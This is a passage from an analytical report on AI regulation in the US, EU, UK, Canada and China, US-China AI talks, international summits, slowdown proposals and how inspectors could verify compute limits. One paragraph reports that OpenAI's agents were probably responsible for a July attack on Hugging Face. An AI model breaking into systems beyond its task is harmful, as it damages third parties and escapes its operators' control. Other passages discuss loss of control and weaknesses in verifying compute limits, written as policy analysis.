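He rejects all three. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that leads last only months.

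Abiri's evidence that rules cost little is weaker. Much of it comes from environmental regulation, which has often pushed companies to invent cleaner products. But an AI company that has to wait for a safety test may have nothing extra to sell afterwards, unlike a carmaker that has developed a cleaner car. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of organisations expected AI governance to help them use AI on a larger scale, but it came from Accenture, a consultancy with an interest in selling advice on AI governance.

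On security, he argues that rivals soon obtain whatever dangerous abilities the leader creates, and that nobody could recall an AGI that had escaped human control. He cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example of caution that worked. Biologists who had paused some genetic engineering experiments agreed on precautions there and then resumed the research, which has continued for decades without any known harm to the public. But restraint was much easier for them because nobody at Asilomar thought the first laboratory to finish would dominate the world.

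Even if deregulation is a mistake, governments may be making it for reasons other than fear of foreign rivals. Abiri himself says that companies and politicians use the race to get what they already want. A government afraid of losing a race to AGI would start with the rules that slow its most advanced developers, while one giving in to lobbyists would drop whatever rules bothered well-connected industries, including rules unrelated to AGI.

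### Deregulation in Washington

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The White House called such requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Alarm about DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain the decision, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier and Trump signed it a week before R1 frightened investors.

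The AI Action Plan went further that July. It directed federal agencies to find and remove rules that held back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It kept some safety work and called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

Testing became the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and also gave the centre the task of opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives it a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of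 about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI also tests Chinese models, so a government worried mainly about China would have good reason to spend more on it.

The Trump administration acts against frontier models when it sees an immediate danger, as when it suspended Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. The same month, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the risk of hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He has, however, resisted permanent rules that apply to everyone.

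### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states have written their own. The White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override those laws. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

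| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House votes for a ten-year ban on state AI rules | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling against a state law |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
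| June 2026 | Two House members draft a three-year freeze | Opposed by 203 state lawmakers |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggests that federal law already overrides some state rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | Under revision, so that stronger state laws would survive |

Supporters of these measures repeatedly brought up China. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ten-year ban, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". AI companies had already asked for similar measures. Abiri quotes their March 2025 submissions to the White House, in which Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership with the government and warned that state rules could undermine national security.

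Only one senator voted to keep the ban on state AI laws, which suggests that few politicians believed the strongest version of this argument, that such laws could let China dominate the century. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clear that it would fail.

California passed the best-known state AI law in September 2025. Large developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York adopted a similar law that December. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

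Federal pressure succeeded in other states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI when the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law much like California's, with added protections for children. A committee passed it without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting senator in his party's primary that June and plans to reintroduce the bill.

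Most leading developers already publish safety plans, so California's law and Fiefia's bill would hardly slow them. That supports Abiri's claim that rules put little burden on developers, but it also means these rules may not make AI much safer. Dropping them seems unlikely to help the United States beat China.

The companies' worry about 50 different sets of rules is easier to understand. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the information needed to do so. Such conflicts are a fair reason for a national standard, but that standard could be strict. CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate that depends on its own assumptions about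 how much faster companies would adopt AI.

Public opinion may now matter more than either argument. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, is adding audit and disclosure requirements for AI that helps build its own successors. Unlike most state laws, such a rule would apply directly to a race to superintelligence.

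### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after he had rejected calls for a slowdown, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Vice President JD Vance presented it as evidence that working with companies was better than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Each company promised four layers of protection:

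1. Controls that monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking, during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

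These are sensible measures, and it helps that close competitors promised them together, because hiring an auditor puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to hire one too. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Companies choose and pay their own AI auditors, as they do their financial auditors, but no regulator inspects the AI auditors' work. A company that neglected the measures in a close race would risk embarrassment, and perhaps an FTC case if it lied to the public about its controls.

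### What the European Union delayed and what it kept

France and Germany are subject to the European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and controlling medical devices. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

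The European Commission's main stated reason for proposing to delay the high-risk AI rules was that the technical standards companies needed were late. This was true, and it would have been unfair to punish companies for failing to meet unfinished standards. But industry had also pushed hard for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused. At a summit in Berlin that November, the French and German governments called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed a longer delay the next day.

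France and Germany had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act before. In November 2023 they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. They said they feared Europe would fall further behind in AI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The final Act still included binding rules for these models.

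Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

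Fear of losing a race to AGI does not seem to have driven European policy, because the EU delayed other AI rules but not those for frontier models. The frontier-model rules started on time even though American diplomats, according to Bloomberg, had urged the Commission to drop the code of practice that explains how to comply with them. The delayed rules apply to banks, employers and manufacturers, which Europe has in large numbers. Most frontier developers are American, so strict rules for them place little burden on European companies.

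### The missing British bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do this. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed a bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers later talked of a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

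In September 2026, more than 70 members of the UK Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The government rejected the proposal, saying it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, the government was still divided over how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

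On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the reporting of serious incidents was only under consideration.

Burnham sounded much more worried on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI which improves itself without human direction had "come a lot closer in recent months". He set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027,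 when Britain leads the group.

British ministers are reluctant to act alone because Britain is competing for American investment and goodwill, and because the AI Security Institute relies on American companies for early access to their models. Rivalry with China explains little of this reluctance. The risk may be smaller than ministers think, because the same companies already have to meet similar requirements in California and the EU. A British law modelled on those would give them little new work.

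### Canada's lapsed act and its replacement

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. Critics in business and civil society called it vague and said it left most of the details for later. It lapsed with all other unfinished government bills in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. His successor's government chose not to revive it, and early talk of less regulation by its AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggests that competitiveness was one reason.

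The Canadian government has since moved back towards regulation. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes taking measures to reduce harmful content and having a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence. In September, Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, in response to reports that ChatGPT had coached the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in late November, when a paediatrician told members of Parliament that chatbots had given children advice on overdosing (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

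Solomon now promises "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* reports a proposed maximum of C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, so only a company with revenue above about C$33 billion could be fined C$1 billion.

The bill would probably cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it applies to any public chatbot capable of simulating a lasting human relationship. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* adds that an assistant available only to an organisation's own staff would probably be exempt. Cohere mostly sells AI of that kind, so most of the burden would fall on American companies. The bill covers what chatbots tell people. To address the danger of losing control of AI, Canada is relying instead on research,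 including C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, and on diplomacy. Carney has discussed an international "technology stability" board with other leaders, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*.

### China's binding rules

China regulated chatbots before the United States or the EU did, although opponents of American regulation sometimes say that Chinese developers face no restrictions. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the chatbot's security, register it with the authorities and ensure that its output conforms to "core socialist values".

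Under official Chinese guidance from 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must test its model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Chinese regulators had registered 346 AI services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content. In the United States, a company can release a chatbot without asking any federal agency for permission.

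China has also loosened its rules. The first draft of the Interim Measures would have required advance approval for every service and made companies guarantee that all output was true, which no chatbot can do. The final version dropped both demands. Abiri cites a Reuters report that Beijing wanted to support the industry, and also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign ones. The State Council also left a comprehensive AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after including one in the previous two years.

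The rules that remain in China's Interim Measures mostly concern political control and apply only to services for the public. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal research is exempt. The Measures would therefore do little to slow a Chinese AGI project or make it safer.

### Rivalry or lobbying

In Abiri's theory, governments loosen AI rules in response to one another, but the dates don't fit this well. China relaxed its draft AI rules in July 2023, and Biden introduced new requirements three months later. Trump removed those requirements in 2025, yet the EU went ahead with its rules for frontier models.

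| Country | Loosened, delayed or dropped | Tightened | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Biden's order; Colorado's law | Laws in California, New York and Connecticut; voluntary accord | Lobbying and party politics, with China as the main argument |
| France and Germany (through the EU) | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | Enforceable duties for general-purpose models | Lobbying, along with late standards |
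| United Kingdom | Promised frontier AI bill | No binding frontier rules | Rivalry, but for American investment and goodwill |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Chatbot bill, not yet law | Neither for the lapse; public anger for the new bill |
| China | Advance approval for every service; comprehensive AI law | Registration, security tests and labels | Rivalry, probably |

The judgement on China is the least certain because Beijing makes policy in private, and Abiri admits that the evidence about its motives is circumstantial. Chinese companies may have lobbied as hard as American ones without leaving a public record.

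## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

Neither the American nor the Chinese government had accepted a slowdown in AI by early December 2026. Trump has rejected one several times, and China's foreign ministry has avoided saying whether China would slow down if others did. The two governments have agreed on smaller measures, such as warning each other about accidents. Some of these agreements appear only in officials' remarks, so it is hard to know how firm they are.

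### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their written accounts of the meeting. Direct talks on AI safety stopped for two years after Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina.

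Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef plants but does not mention AI.

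On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Xi came to Washington that week, and afterwards the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet.

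The fact sheet is an American summary, not a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese account limits what either country may build.

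The fact sheet does not define an incident either, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why these details matter. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have blamed the American government. A quick warning could have prevented retaliation, but Washington could have given one only if OpenAI had found the problem and reported it in time.

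The channel will also be useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is a good reason for the two governments to form what Kelly and colleagues call "a habit of talking" before a crisis.

American officials have said that talking does not mean slowing down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said only that AI must always stay under human control, which does not commit either country to slowing down.

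The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls and while China was threatening countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but reported no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The details of the incident channel were due to be settled within days, Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, but neither government appears to have published any by early December.

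The day after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did sign a joint declaration on strategic stability that day, Realitatea reports in *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), so the leaders were willing to put some security matters in writing.

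If Bessent is right, the new understanding goes further than the 2024 one because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But it doesn't define "major" or "involved", and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep even the narrower 2024 promise.

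Trump's own position is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, although in Shenzhen he had opposed "globalist" ones. He may have meant that each country should write its own.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit is very unlikely to produce an agreement to slow down, because the United States, its host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

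### From Bletchley to Delhi

A series of international summits has tried to bring in other countries. The safety commitments became weaker as the series went on.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | What it added on safety | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A shared warning of catastrophic harm, and an international scientific report | It was the first |
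| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Company promises to set limits on risk, and a plan for governments to define severe risks | China's signature |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Very little | The focus on severe risks |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | Company promises to share data on how people use AI and to test it in more languages | The plan to define severe risks together |

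At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At Seoul, companies promised to hold back models that were too risky, which was the closest the summits came to a rule about stopping. No government was responsible for enforcing that promise.

In Paris the French hosts put jobs, investment and public uses of AI first. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, complaining that the statement contained too little about national security and global governance. India then got both countries to sign a voluntary declaration mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

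The summits therefore seem to show that almost every country will sign a statement that requires very little of it. None of the four summits included a request for any country to develop AI more slowly. They did produce some useful things, including the scientific report that began at Bletchley, which Yoshua Bengio still leads. It gives governments a common account of the risks even when they disagree about what to do.

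### Who would have to slow down, and what would happen to a cheat

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposes three steps. Leading companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, and then coordinate how fast their models improve. In the third step, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

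The second step is harder. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies would probably need the government's permission to agree on a slower schedule. If no law enforced the agreement, a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment and a renewed race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the fear of a renewed race can be enough to hold the agreement together if each company quickly sees what the others are doing, which the evaluators could help them do.

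The third step needs China's agreement, and China has little reason to agree while the chip controls stay in place. Amodei wants to keep the controls because they let American companies slow down without being overtaken.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion has begun. Once those signs appeared, governments would hold a global convention to write treaties for what came next, and the leading developers would pause briefly while it met. Nobody would have to slow down before then. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy could sign the agreement because they expect never to have to act on it.

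The proposal's weakness is its timing, because the convention would meet just when a lead looked most valuable. Abraham and colleagues found that restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI looks close. A leading country that ignored the trigger would anger countries that might soon be too weak to punish it. The proposal would still be better than no plan, since officials who had rehearsed a pause could start one faster.

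MIRI published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had already used about three times as many to train the model underneath R1. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A group small enough to avoid monitoring could not quickly break the training limit, because 16 H100s at typical efficiency would need about five years to do 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

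Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a country that broke the rules, or refused to join and built dangerous AI anyway, would first face sanctions and a ban on chip sales. If these failed, the coalition could sabotage or even bomb its data centres. Mutual assured AI malfunction involves a similar threat, but under the treaty everyone would know which rule the target had broken, which would remove some of the danger of a mistake. Threatening the United States or China would be no easier, though, and the treaty would probably collapse if either left.

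Other researchers want countries that can't win the race to stop it. In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed a coalition of middle powers that would give up superintelligence and restrict trade with any country that pursued it, including the United States and China. The restrictions would hurt more as more countries joined. In the worst case, members would treat a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and claim the right to defend themselves.

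Such a coalition would have some power if it included the Netherlands, home of ASML; Taiwan, home of TSMC; and South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Without these suppliers, neither superpower could build many new advanced chips for years. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and Canada sends most of its exports to the United States. The United States could punish them long before a shortage of new chips stopped American laboratories, which already have millions of chips.

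Middle powers' own proposals are much gentler. Neither Mark Carney's "technology stability" board nor Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact involves threats. Canada, Britain, France and Germany may have more influence as inspectors than as enforcers. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and China might accept a Canadian or French inspector more readily than an American one. The four countries could also pay for inspection equipment now, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

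### What inspectors could count

Good inspection could resolve a trust dilemma, but AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Inspectors can still estimate how much computing goes into a model:

calculations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Inspectors would start with the chips. At a small number of TSMC's plants, they could record nearly every new leading-edge chip and follow it to its buyer. China would also have to let them into its own chip plants. Existing chips would be harder to count. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide some before the count began.

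The next task is to find the data centres. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can detect a site that size by its power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a hospital might use, and could sit in an ordinary office building.

Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors need another way to find out. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check without revealing a company's secrets:

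1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the program.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat small parts of the recorded run on a trusted computer. If the fingerprints don't match, the developer has done something it did not declare.

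Random checks can catch cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the misused ones is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they would catch the company about 95% of the time. Sampling doesn't help if the secret chips are in an undeclared building.

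Training has also become harder to distinguish from serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers. In 2025 a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology, so the United States and China could not yet rely on all six.

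### What inspectors could miss

An improved algorithm may be a few pages of code, and a researcher can remember the idea behind it. Better algorithms also weaken every check on chips, because anyone cheating needs fewer chips.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. The table applies that rate to a model that would take 50,000 H100s three months to train at the start of an agreement.

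| Years after the agreement | H100s needed for the same three-month run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2 | 6,250 | 9 megawatts |
| 4 | 780 | 1 megawatt |
| 6 | 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 8 | 12 | 17 kilowatts |

At first the project would be easy to see from space. After four years it would fit in an office building, and after eight it would need fewer chips than MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep without monitoring. Faster chips would make it even smaller.

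These numbers are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, which puts the year-four figure between about 60 and 4,600 chips. A slowdown would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most in very large training runs. If so, a small hidden project would gain less than the table suggests.

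Even so, an agreement that only limited chips would gradually stop working. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would end up inspecting universities and small businesses. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive and harder to check. Inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers, and whistleblowers in China would take an enormous risk. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control, but an agreement to delay AGI can't rely on that.

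### A comparison with the missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Verifying the 1987 INF Treaty posed a problem much like that of inspecting a data centre with both legal and illegal uses. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate. They could measure large containers and X-ray some of the missiles inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Before the treaty, many people would have thought it absurd that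 either country would allow this.

So rivals can sometimes agree to admit inspectors to their most sensitive sites. But the inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier job than inspectors of AI would have. Missiles are many metres long and can't be copied onto a hard drive as an AI model can. The difference between a legal missile and an illegal one also stayed the same for all 13 years of inspections, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would keep falling.

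The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how long it can take to respond to cheating. American officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile as early as 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It could tolerate the delay because it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. In a race to superintelligence, a country that had cheated for 11 years would already have won, or lost control of its system.

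Under an AI agreement, each country would therefore need enough time to discover and stop a secret project before it produced a dangerous system. If inspectors needed a year to discover the project and the other country needed another six months to respond, the agreement would be safe only if it stopped everyone at least 18 months short of such a system. A limit far below today's best models would leave plenty of time, but companies would have to stop developing some of their most profitable products. A limit just above today's best models would cost companies much less, but it would leave inspectors hardly any time if superintelligence turned out to be close.
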